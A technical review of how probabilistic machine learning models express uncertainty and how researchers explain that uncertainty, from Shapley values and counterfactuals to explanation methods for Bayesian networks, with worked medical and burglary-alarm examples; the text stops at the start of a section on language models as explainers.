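# Explaining probabilistic machine learning models and their uncertainty

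## Predictive distributions and methods of explanation

A probabilistic machine learning model learns from data to assign a probability to every possible outcome, whereas an ordinary model returns a single answer. Doctors, lenders and engineers can use such models when the right action depends on how certain a prediction is. Explainable AI is research on methods for showing people why a model gave a particular output. Most of these methods explain one number or label, so it is less clear what to explain when a model returns a distribution over outcomes, or also holds a distribution over its own parameters.

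### From one answer to a distribution

CRASH is a statistical model that estimates how patients will fare after a traumatic brain injury. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) applied it to a hypothetical 54-year-old in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. A point prediction for this patient would be a label such as "unfavourable outcome", meaning death or severe disability at six months. The predictive distribution gives the probability of each outcome, 0.59 for unfavourable and 0.41 for favourable. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give the same label. When the outcome is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the predictive distribution is a curve over all possible values, and the point prediction is usually its mean.

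CRASH also returns a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.693 around the 0.59. This interval concerns the risk itself, which is uncertain because the model was fitted to a finite sample of patients. Such intervals can be very wide. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from a random 500 of them, then refitted each model 10,000 times on resampled data. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor who sees only the 0.24 cannot tell that the evidence is compatible with both a fairly low risk and a very high one.

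### How models express uncertainty

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of adjustable numbers, its weights, and ordinary training settles on one value for each. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Training updates the prior to a posterior, which favours the weights that fit the data well. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

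p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the outcome, D the training data and w the weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners either sample weights from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. Averaging also matters in simpler models. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or more. The best-fitting equation put his risk at 0.051, but the average over many refitted versions was 0.047, which would reverse his decision.

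Gaussian processes place a distribution directly on functions rather than on weights. The modeller chooses a covariance function, which specifies how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, usually more similar the closer the inputs are. Given the training data, a formula then gives a predictive mean and variance for any new input. With the common choices of covariance function, the variance is small near the training points and grows with distance from them. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, class the method as non-parametric Bayesian inference, which means that no fixed set of parameters limits the functions it can represent. A Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process when its layers are infinitely wide.

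An ensemble is cruder and often works better. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016) proposed deep ensembles, which train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, average their predictions, and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Five networks are common in practice, and they take five times the computation of one. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) had already introduced a method that needs only one trained network. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. The paper showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, so a practitioner can leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network many times, and read the spread of the answers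 as uncertainty. This procedure is called Monte Carlo dropout. The random versions of the network are similar to one another, though, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that the method tends to understate uncertainty for inputs far from the training data.

Conformal prediction is applied to a trained model and returns a set of answers instead of a distribution. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes the procedure. The user picks a tolerable error rate α and a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. The user then computes this score for the true answers in a held-out calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. These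 sets include the true answer at least 90% of the time, whatever the underlying model, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. The guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. It also holds only on average, so the sets may include the true answer less than 90% of the time for one group of patients and more often for another.

None of these families is best for every purpose. Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian networks in independent benchmarks, though the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated (their probabilities match observed frequencies). In an image-classification benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single ordinary network was hard to beat at flagging its own likely mistakes, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting kinds of images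 absent from the training data.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Those two tasks draw on different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50/50 odds for both, but could look up only the second answer. In the heart-attack case, a perfectly known risk of 0.24 would still leave aleatoric uncertainty about whether this patient will die. The interval from 0.08 to 0.58 expresses additional, epistemic uncertainty about the risk itself.

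To put numbers on the two, researchers commonly use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two outcomes, entropy runs from 0, when one outcome is certain, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when the odds are even. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

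The first term on the right serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew which member to trust. The disagreement, or mutual information, serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty and is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

Consider some ensembles of two members, each asked whether a patient has a disease. All of them average to 50/50.

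| Member 1 (yes/no) | Member 2 (yes/no) | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

These cases call for different responses, but the averaged prediction does not distinguish them. In the top row, both members give each outcome a probability of one half, and more records of the same kind would probably not change that. In the second row, each member gives a different outcome a probability of one, so one member must be wrong, and records of similar patients could show which. The bottom row is closer to what real ensembles produce. Researchers dispute how well the two terms measure the two uncertainties, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer et al., 2022) examines this question.

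When the outcome is numeric, variance takes the place of entropy. Suppose one member predicts a hospital stay of 4 days and another predicts 6, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric part is the average of the two variances, which is 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the two means around 5, which is also 1, so the total variance is 2.

In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), the members of an ensemble performed almost equally well on the whole dataset. They still disagreed strongly about some patients, and so about the best decision for them.

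### Methods of explanation

The most common form of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. One popular method, LIME, fits a linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input and uses the linear model's weights as the scores.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, approach the problem by treating features as players who share a payoff. The method needs a value function v(S), a rule that says what a set S of known features is worth. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the usual choice: v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S take this input's values and the others vary as they do in the data. Other choices are possible, and they explain other things. The Shapley value of feature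 j, among d features, is then

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of j, that is, how much the value changes when j joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

A hypothetical model uses age and blood pressure to predict risk, and it gives one patient a risk of 0.24. The average risk is 0.07 when neither feature is known. Knowing only the patient's age raises it to 0.15, and knowing only the blood pressure raises it to 0.11. Age therefore adds 0.08 when it comes first (0.15 − 0.07) and 0.13 when it comes second (0.24 − 0.11), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.105. Blood pressure adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.09 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.065. The two values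 sum to 0.17, the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk.

That exact accounting is one of a handful of properties, and only the Shapley formula satisfies all of them. Calculating the result exactly requires a value of v for every set of features, which means four values for two features and more than a million for twenty. Most software therefore estimates the result from a sample of the sets.

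Gradient-based methods need less computation and suit neural networks. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes it for all features in one pass. A plain gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input, and it can be near zero for an important feature if the output has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplying each feature's average by the feature's change from the baseline. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the input.

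A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, whereas an attribution scores the input's features. For example, a loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. To find a counterfactual, an algorithm searches for the input closest to the original that gets the desired output. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) notes that a naive search can return impossible inputs, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan had their age been −10. Researchers therefore restrict the search, either with explicit rules or with a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like. Several counterfactuals usually exist for the same input. They also describe only how the model behaves, because changing one entry on the form ignores what else would change in the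 applicant's life.

### "Why this answer?" and "why so unsure?"

Feature attributions can explain a model's prediction or its uncertainty. The Shapley calculation above is one way to explain a prediction. An uncertainty attribution instead explains a measure of uncertainty, such as the width of an interval or an entropy, and the features responsible may be different. For example, age might account for most of a patient's predicted risk, while the uncertainty comes from a combination of symptoms that few patients in the training data had. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system that shows doctors which patterns in the input led to high uncertainty, so that they can decide what to do about it.

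Antorán and colleagues suggest explaining the prediction when uncertainty is low and explaining the uncertainty when it is high, because an uncertain prediction may be wrong and may owe much to accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, that have nothing to do with the input. A study by Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, partly supports this advice. They fitted five types of model to data from the same 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The models were similarly good at ranking patients by risk, but their estimates for one patient ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, partly because some of the models were poorly calibrated. Yet a blood test for clotting and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely were the two most important features in all five models. An explanation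 of a prediction can therefore be fairly stable across models even when the prediction is not. A doctor treating that patient would gain little from hearing again that the blood test mattered, and more from learning why the estimates differ so much.

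## How far explanation research has lagged, and the practical causes

Since at least 2020, researchers who work on explaining the uncertainty of machine learning models have called their subject neglected. Their wording has barely changed, but the number of earlier methods they cite has grown from one to about ten. Work on explaining uncertainty still lags behind work on explaining predictions, but by less than these researchers imply.

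### What researchers have said

In 2020, Antorán and colleagues found "little work at the intersection" of uncertainty estimation and interpretability. They knew of one method, published by Depeweg and colleagues in 2017. It measures how strongly the uncertainty responds to each feature and averages the result over a test set, so it ranks features for the model as a whole rather than for a single input. Antorán and colleagues proposed CLUE, which looks for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. In 2023, Watson and colleagues still found "very little work" and named CLUE as the notable exception.

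Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, called the question of how to explain predictive uncertainty "scarcely studied" and described three earlier approaches. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, called it "rarely studied" but reviewed nine. By March 2026, Schiller and colleagues could cite nine papers on uncertainty attribution in addition to CLUE, and described an "emerging research field".

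Each of these statements is weak evidence by itself, because authors usually introduce a method by pointing to a gap and do not always know what others have done. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody had yet conceived an explanation method for such networks, although CLUE had appeared the year before. They may have left it out because it explains a network's uncertainty, while theirs explains the network's predictions.

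The gap that authors describe has also narrowed. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, start from existing methods for explaining the uncertainty of a single number. They found no method for several connected numbers, such as forecasts of the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. None of the three models they tested is a Bayesian neural network, and one of them, Chronos, is a pretrained model that can forecast time series outside its training data. Models that return distributions, and the need to explain them, are now common well outside Bayesian statistics.

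### What a systematic survey found

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Concerning Uncertainty*, counted the papers that combine uncertainty with explanation. Their search of the databases IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, which closed on 5 April 2025, returned 184 papers. They kept 74 after reading the abstracts, added five from reference lists, and read all 79 in full. They then dropped 32, mostly because the papers did not quantify uncertainty or had nothing to do with explanation. The survey gives the final number as 46, though 79 minus 32 is 47, and it gives several of its counts out of 47.

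| Year of publication | Papers in the survey's table |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 22 |
| 2025 (to 5 April) | 6 |

The rise after 2022 is steep, but the total number of explanation papers may have risen just as fast. The survey does not give that total for the same period, so the rise does not show that the lag is closing.

Bayesian methods were the most common way to measure uncertainty, used in 17 of 47 papers. Seven papers used calibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities or intervals to match what happens in practice, and six used Monte Carlo dropout. These figures are approximate at best, because the survey also counts eight calibration papers among the 28 published from 2024 onwards, more than the seven it gives for the whole period.

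Most of the studies judged an explanation by the accuracy of the underlying model or by how stable the scores were. Löfström and colleagues found only a few that involved users, typically in healthcare and human-computer interaction, and those often relied on experts' opinions about whether an explanation made sense. The literature therefore contains little evidence on whether explanations that include uncertainty help people make better decisions.

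The survey omits some of the best-known papers. Its table and reference list do not include CLUE, the information-theoretic Shapley values of Watson and colleagues, or GP-SHAP, a method for Gaussian processes that Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) introduced in *Explaining the Uncertain*. All three are conference papers that came out well before the search closed, and the survey accepted conference papers. At least six of the nine works that Iversen and colleagues review are missing from the table. The search probably missed papers because many of its queries covered only the keywords that authors attach to their papers, and machine learning conference papers often have none. Löfström and colleagues also ran a check with an AI-generated overview from Scopus, another database, but it added nothing to their list.

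The survey's definition is also too broad to show how many papers explain a model's uncertainty. It also covers papers that use uncertainty to improve an explanation and papers that measure how reliable an explanation is. The survey therefore counts both BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, and the method of Bley and colleagues, although only the latter explains why a model is uncertain. Judging by their titles, about six of the 46 papers set out to explain or interpret a model's uncertainty, and some others may do so in part. So 46 overstates the number of papers in the sample that explain uncertainty, and the sample leaves out much of the other work that does.

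### The cost of Bayesian deep learning

One likely cause of the lag is that few practitioners use Bayesian neural networks, so few have needed to explain one. Iversen and colleagues say that these networks have not spread as widely as ordinary ones because they take a lot of computation and are complicated to train. Sommer and Rügamer agree in *Position* (2026) that few people sample network weights in practice, and they report that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as much computation as it does now. Bayesian neural networks also need more computation after training, because every prediction requires drawing many sets of weights and running the network once for each (*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, 2025). Computational demands also limit research on explanations. Schiller and colleagues left deep ensembles out of their comparison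 because the ensembles required too much computation.

This obstacle is shrinking. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that comes before it. On one small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 separately trained networks to match a single sampling run, and took longer. They also cite competitive results for an image model with 73 million weights and for a language model with 8 billion weights, of which 218 million were sampled. However, they are arguing for sampling, and they acknowledge that it is typically used on networks with only millions of weights.

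There is good evidence of low adoption and heavy computational demands, but it is an inference that these held back explanation research. They also cannot account for the whole gap. Gaussian processes are widely used, yet in 2023 Chau and colleagues found no Shapley method designed for them. Researchers could also have explained the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities without Bayesian methods.

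### The cost of explaining every sample

A posterior contains many versions of a model, and estimating the full explanation distribution requires explaining many of them. Bykov and colleagues drew 100 explanations for each of 10,000 test images, or a million explanations for one type of network. Some explanation methods also need many evaluations for each explanation. If Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at 50 points between the baseline and the input, explaining one image takes 5,000 evaluations with 100 sampled networks, compared with 50 for a single network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that Integrated Gradients requires too much computation to be practical for a language model with a trillion weights, even without sampling. Chau and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier approach to explaining Gaussian processes, which draws many functions from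 the process and explains each one separately.

For some explanation methods, a researcher can explain the sampled networks one at a time and average the results, without holding all the networks in memory, though the number of explanations stays the same. Bykov and colleagues prove that for gradients, Integrated Gradients and a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the average of the explanations equals the explanation of the average prediction. For example, if one sampled network responds to a feature with a slope of 2 and another with a slope of 4, their averaged prediction has a slope of 3, which is also the average of the two gradients.

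The Shapley values of a Gaussian process are weighted sums of jointly normal quantities, so they are jointly normal too. GP-SHAP computes their mean and covariance with a formula and doesn't need to sample functions. With many features, it still has to sample feature sets, as other Shapley methods do.

Many uncertainty attributions avoid the problem because they explain one measure of uncertainty instead of every sampled model. Iversen and colleagues give a network a second output, which estimates the variance of the noise in the data, and explain that output directly. This requires no sampling, but it covers only aleatoric uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty by how badly a model reconstructs the features of an input. This takes even less computation because the error for each feature already serves as an explanation. The computation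 needed to explain every sample therefore mainly holds back research on explanation distributions.

### Uncertainty estimates as explanations

Bayesian models are partly transparent, which may have led some researchers to think they needed no further explanation. The prior makes a model's assumptions explicit, and some models also show which features matter. In many Gaussian processes, the covariance function has a length scale for each feature, and a short one means that the output changes quickly as that feature changes. Chau and colleagues note that only some covariance functions have length scales, and that these describe the model as a whole rather than a particular prediction. In a Bayesian neural network, a distribution over millions of weights is no easier to interpret than the weights themselves. Bykov and colleagues grant these networks a "limited form of transparency" through the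 prior, but add that it does not explain individual predictions.

*Explainability through uncertainty*, a 2024 paper by Arthur Thuy and Dries Benoit that Löfström and colleagues cite, takes the stronger view that an uncertainty estimate is itself an explanation. Users can judge from the estimate how far to trust a particular output, and a system can use it to refuse doubtful cases and pass them to a person. Löfström and colleagues partly accept this view, since one category in their survey consists of methods that treat uncertainty as an explanatory signal. But they admit that the boundary is unclear, and could not say whether a chart of a feature's value and its variance is an explanation or only a description of the data.

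The disagreement is about what explanations are for. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop at which 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers tried to define explainability. One of their definitions was that explainability lets people and models make better decisions together than either could alone. An uncertainty estimate can do this, since a doctor who sees a wide interval around a patient's risk may order more tests.

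Bhatt and colleagues write in their summary that explainability should help people understand a model's reasoning and contest it when necessary. But an interval gives a doctor no reasoning to contest. Two patients could have the same interval, one because the training data contained few people of that age and the other because of an unusual blood test. Repeating the test might help the second patient but wouldn't help the first. Some workshop participants regarded uncertainty as a complement to an explanation, which seems the better view.

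Thuy and Benoit's paper shows that researchers do hold the stronger view. But none of these works shows that this view discouraged anyone from developing explanations of uncertainty, so it is only a plausible cause of the lag.

### Software built for one number

Standard explanation tools require a model to return one number, so people who apply them to a probabilistic model usually explain its mean. Cresswell observes that LIME and similar methods work on point predictions and ignore the model's uncertainty. In a simple example from Watson and colleagues, the outcome follows a normal distribution whose mean is one feature, X, and whose standard deviation is another, Z. A Shapley explanation of the mean gives all the credit to X and none to Z, although Z alone determines how uncertain the prediction is.

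This restriction is easy to work around because variance, entropy and interval width are all single numbers, which the same tools can explain. Iversen and colleagues ran standard explanation methods on their added variance output, and in most of their tests these methods did better than CLUE and the method of Watson and colleagues. Bley and colleagues applied standard tools to the variance of an ensemble's predictions and found the results less faithful than those of their own purpose-built method. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns noise in the data and the second disagreement between models.

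Software is therefore the least convincing of the proposed causes, and none of these authors blames it for the gap. Having to explain a single number is more of a constraint when the output is a set or a joint forecast, but the difficulty there is deciding what to explain, which new software would not settle. For example, Cresswell argues that a whole conformal prediction set is harder to explain than the top answer, especially when the answers in the set are incompatible.

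### Separate research communities

Research on explanation and research on uncertainty developed largely separately. Cresswell calls work on trustworthy AI "siloed", and Löfström and colleagues found that early papers mostly treated the two subjects separately and that the subjects began to converge around 2023. The omissions described above fit this account. In another example, Chau and colleagues report that the explanation literature had made almost no use of game theorists' existing work on games with random payoffs, which a Shapley method for Gaussian processes needs.

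The separation was never complete. Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller wrote the workshop report, and they wrote the CLUE paper with researchers who work on Bayesian methods. Iversen and colleagues point out that uncertainty has long been central to research on causal inference, Gaussian processes and graphical models. Research on explaining Bayesian networks, a type of graphical model, is much older than any of the methods above.

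There is good evidence that research on explanation and research on uncertainty were separate fields, but it is less clear that this separation caused the lag. Saying that few people worked on both subjects is close to saying that few papers combined them. Something must also have kept the fields apart, and one possibility is the lack of agreed tests for explanations of uncertainty. Researchers can evaluate a new method for explaining predictions with Quantus, a software package with more than 30 metrics. Studies of uncertainty attribution have mostly chosen their own metrics, which makes it harder to show that a new method is an improvement.

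## Explanation in Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks are an exception to this lag, because researchers have worked on explaining them since the 1980s. The expert systems of that decade gave advice in fields such as medicine, and their developers learned early that accuracy alone did not persuade people to use them. According to *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2011), the medical program MYCIN matched or beat specialists at diagnosis, but doctors were reluctant to use it, largely because it could not explain its advice clearly.

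Programs that calculated with probabilities seemed even harder to explain than MYCIN, whose rules were at least modelled on human reasoning. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 1987) quotes the claim, from a handbook of artificial intelligence, that there was "no easy way" to make such calculations understandable to outsiders. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 1989) states that builders of expert systems had largely overlooked Bayesian networks because inference in them did not resemble human reasoning. Both papers proposed ways to explain probabilistic inference.

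### A network with three variables

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow usually runs from a cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it, and each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state:

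P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Suppose a house alarm responds to burglaries and, less reliably, to earthquakes. On any night the probability of a burglary is 0.01 and that of an earthquake is 0.02, and neither affects the other. The alarm has this table:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.97 |
| yes | no | 0.95 |
| no | yes | 0.30 |
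| no | no | 0.001 |

The probability of a burglary and an alarm together is 0.01 × (0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0095. The probability of an alarm without a burglary is 0.99 × (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.0069. Once the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0069), or 0.58. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls to 0.03. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so there is less reason to suspect a burglar. This effect is called explaining away. If nothing were known about the alarm, news of an earthquake would not change the probability of a burglary.

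Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out exactly when explaining away happens. Two independent causes of an observed effect explain each other away when the effect's probability with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities under each cause alone. Here, 0.97 × 0.001 is less than 0.95 × 0.30. When the first product is larger, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. For example, smoke can mean that flammable material met a spark, so finding the material makes a spark more likely.

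### What there is to explain

Yuan and colleagues divide explanation into three tasks, following a 2002 review by Lacave and Díez. Explaining the model means presenting what the network contains, such as how reliably an earthquake sets off the alarm. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the radio report lowered the probability of a burglary from 0.58 to 0.03. Explaining the evidence means finding the hidden events that best account for what someone observed, which might be just a burglary.

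*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) added the explanation of decisions, which concerns whether people know enough to act and what else they should find out. It includes the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same if hidden facts became known. Suppose the owner calls the police whenever the probability of a burglary exceeds 0.5. The alarm alone justifies a call, but there is a 0.37 chance that an earthquake has happened, and learning of it would reverse the decision. The same-decision probability is 0.63, so it may be worth checking the radio for news of an earthquake before calling.

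### Explaining the reasoning

The weight of evidence measures how strongly an observation e supports a hypothesis h:

w = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Adding its logarithm to the log odds before the observation gives the log odds after it. The alarm is about 136 times as likely with a burglary as without one, so its weight is ln 136, or 4.91. Adding this weight to the log odds changes the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1.4 to 1, which matches the earlier probability of 0.58.

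The weight of an observation depends on what people already know. An earthquake has no weight for or against a burglary by itself, but after the alarm its weight is −3.74. If people learn of the earthquake first, the alarm adds only 1.17, because the earthquake might well have set it off. A Shapley calculation on the log odds would average each observation's weight over the two orders, giving 3.04 to the alarm and −1.87 to the earthquake. These scores add up to the correct total, but they don't show that the earthquake matters only because of the alarm.

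Explanation methods for Bayesian networks try to show how observations lead to a conclusion. Most of them measure the effect of each observation, drop those with little effect, separate supporting from conflicting evidence, and trace the path from the evidence to the conclusion, according to *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020).

Henrion and Druzdzel began by recording how people reason aloud. In one of their problems, a man starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to a cat. He sees small paw prints, then hears a dog bark. Some people worked through the consequences one at a time: the dog explains the prints, so a cat is less likely, so an allergy is less likely, so a cold is more likely. More often, people compared whole stories, such as one in which the man has a cold and the dog left the prints.

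Henrion and Druzdzel built a program that explained its results with whole stories. To explain why a cold had a probability of 0.52 after the sneeze alone, it compared "cold and no cat" (0.47) with "no cold and a cat causing allergy" (0.48) and grouped the remaining cases together. They also set out an algorithm for step-by-step explanations, which give the direction of each change in probability but not its size. Stories show the sizes but omit unlikely cases, and Henrion and Druzdzel concede that in medicine an unlikely story that ends in death may be worth mentioning.

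*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds the separate paths by which evidence reaches the variable of interest, scores each path on a log-odds scale and describes the strongest in sentences. The method uses "strongly" for a change between 1 and 10 and "weakly" for one between 0.1 and 0.5. However, the paths only approximate the network's calculation. On seven networks, the probabilities they implied differed from those of a standard algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, although the ranking of cases was nearly the same. Errors of that size could easily change a decision that depends on a threshold.

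### Explaining the evidence

The most probable explanation is the most likely joint assignment of values to all the unobserved variables. Given that the alarm went off, it is a burglary without an earthquake, with probability 0.57.

The most probable combination of values for several variables can include a value that is not the most probable one for its variable. Suppose two hidden binary variables take the values (0,0) with probability 0.4, (1,0) with probability 0.3 and (1,1) with probability 0.3. The most probable explanation is (0,0), which sets the first variable to 0. Yet that variable equals 1 with probability 0.6, split between two combinations that are each less probable than (0,0). Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately gives (1,0), which has a joint probability of only 0.3. With other distributions, this approach can even produce a combination that never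 occurs.

Describing the same facts in more detail can cause this problem. Yuan and colleagues discuss a Mr Smith, who usually goes hiking when healthy and stays at home otherwise. He returns from his holiday alive. If the network has one category for hiking, the best explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 equally likely trails, the best explanation is that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, because no single trail is very probable. With their numbers, the probability that he was healthy is 0.84 in both versions.

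The most probable explanation also includes irrelevant details. Derks and de Waal use the Asia network, a well-known teaching example about lung disease, to explain a patient's shortness of breath. The explanation includes bronchitis and smoking, but also whether the patient visited Asia and what an X-ray would show.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, the Most Relevant Explanation, can leave variables out. It chooses the partial assignment whose odds increase by the largest factor given the evidence. For the breathless patient, Derks and de Waal find that this is bronchitis alone, with a factor of 6.1, compared with 2.0 for the next best explanation. In the alarm network, "burglary" has a factor of 136 and "burglary and no earthquake" has a factor of 132, so the method leaves out the earthquake variable.

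This remedy also has a weakness, because a large increase in the odds does not make an explanation probable. Evidence that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies its odds by about 101, while evidence that raises the probability of a common disease from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by only 36. The rare disease therefore gets the higher score, which would mislead a doctor who wants to know what the patient probably has.

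*Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008) proposes building an explanation one variable at a time, adding at each step the variable with the most causal influence on the observation. Yuan and colleagues object that such a search can miss causes that matter only in combination.

### Whether people follow the explanations

Both remedies, the Most Relevant Explanation and the causal trees, resemble human explanations more closely than the most probable explanation does. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams et al., 2013) compared them using invented cases about alien diseases and lake ecology. Participants wrote their own explanations in one experiment and rated supplied explanations in another, and both remedies fitted their answers better in each. This is evidence about which explanations people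 prefer, not about whether these explanations improve their judgement.

Elsaesser had tested understanding more directly. Two groups of about 50 technical staff answered seven probability problems, and one group also saw a short verbal explanation with each problem. Most people without the explanation ignored how common the condition was, a well-known error. Those who saw it shifted noticeably towards the correct answer. Elsaesser called the result preliminary, and each problem involved only one piece of evidence, which is much simpler than a network.

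Some later studies relied on participants' opinions. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people a homicide case as a bare network and through four explanation methods. Eleven thought the bare network gave the most insight, more than chose any of the explanation methods, and 13 could not reach a conclusion from one of the methods. Sevilla and colleagues had better results with their own method. The 21 people whose answers they kept rated it 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the reasoning, compared with 3.2 each for a plain statement of the result and an older method. But these participants came from the researchers' professional network and mostly worked in computing.

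Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, then tried the method on 124 people recruited online. Most said the explanations were clear and increased their trust, but the study didn't test whether that extra trust was justified. The results also overstate how well the public would cope, because the analysis excluded everyone who scored below four out of five on an introductory quiz. Everyone saw the prediction first without an explanation and then with one, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing it twice. Some participants noticed that the wording didn't match the numbers. In one case, a path was described as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage to a car, while the diagram showed a rise from 12.8% to 55.3% after all the evidence was included.

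So a readable graph does not make individual predictions easy to understand. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* that people struggle with these networks despite their reputation for transparency.

### Language models as explainers

*An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) gives an example with only five variables. A jury acquits a defendant and then learns of earlier offences. In this network guilty people are more likely to have a record, yet after the acquittal the record supports innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.66. This happens through explaining away, because a record makes a charge more likely even without hard evidence and so explains why an innocent person was on trial.

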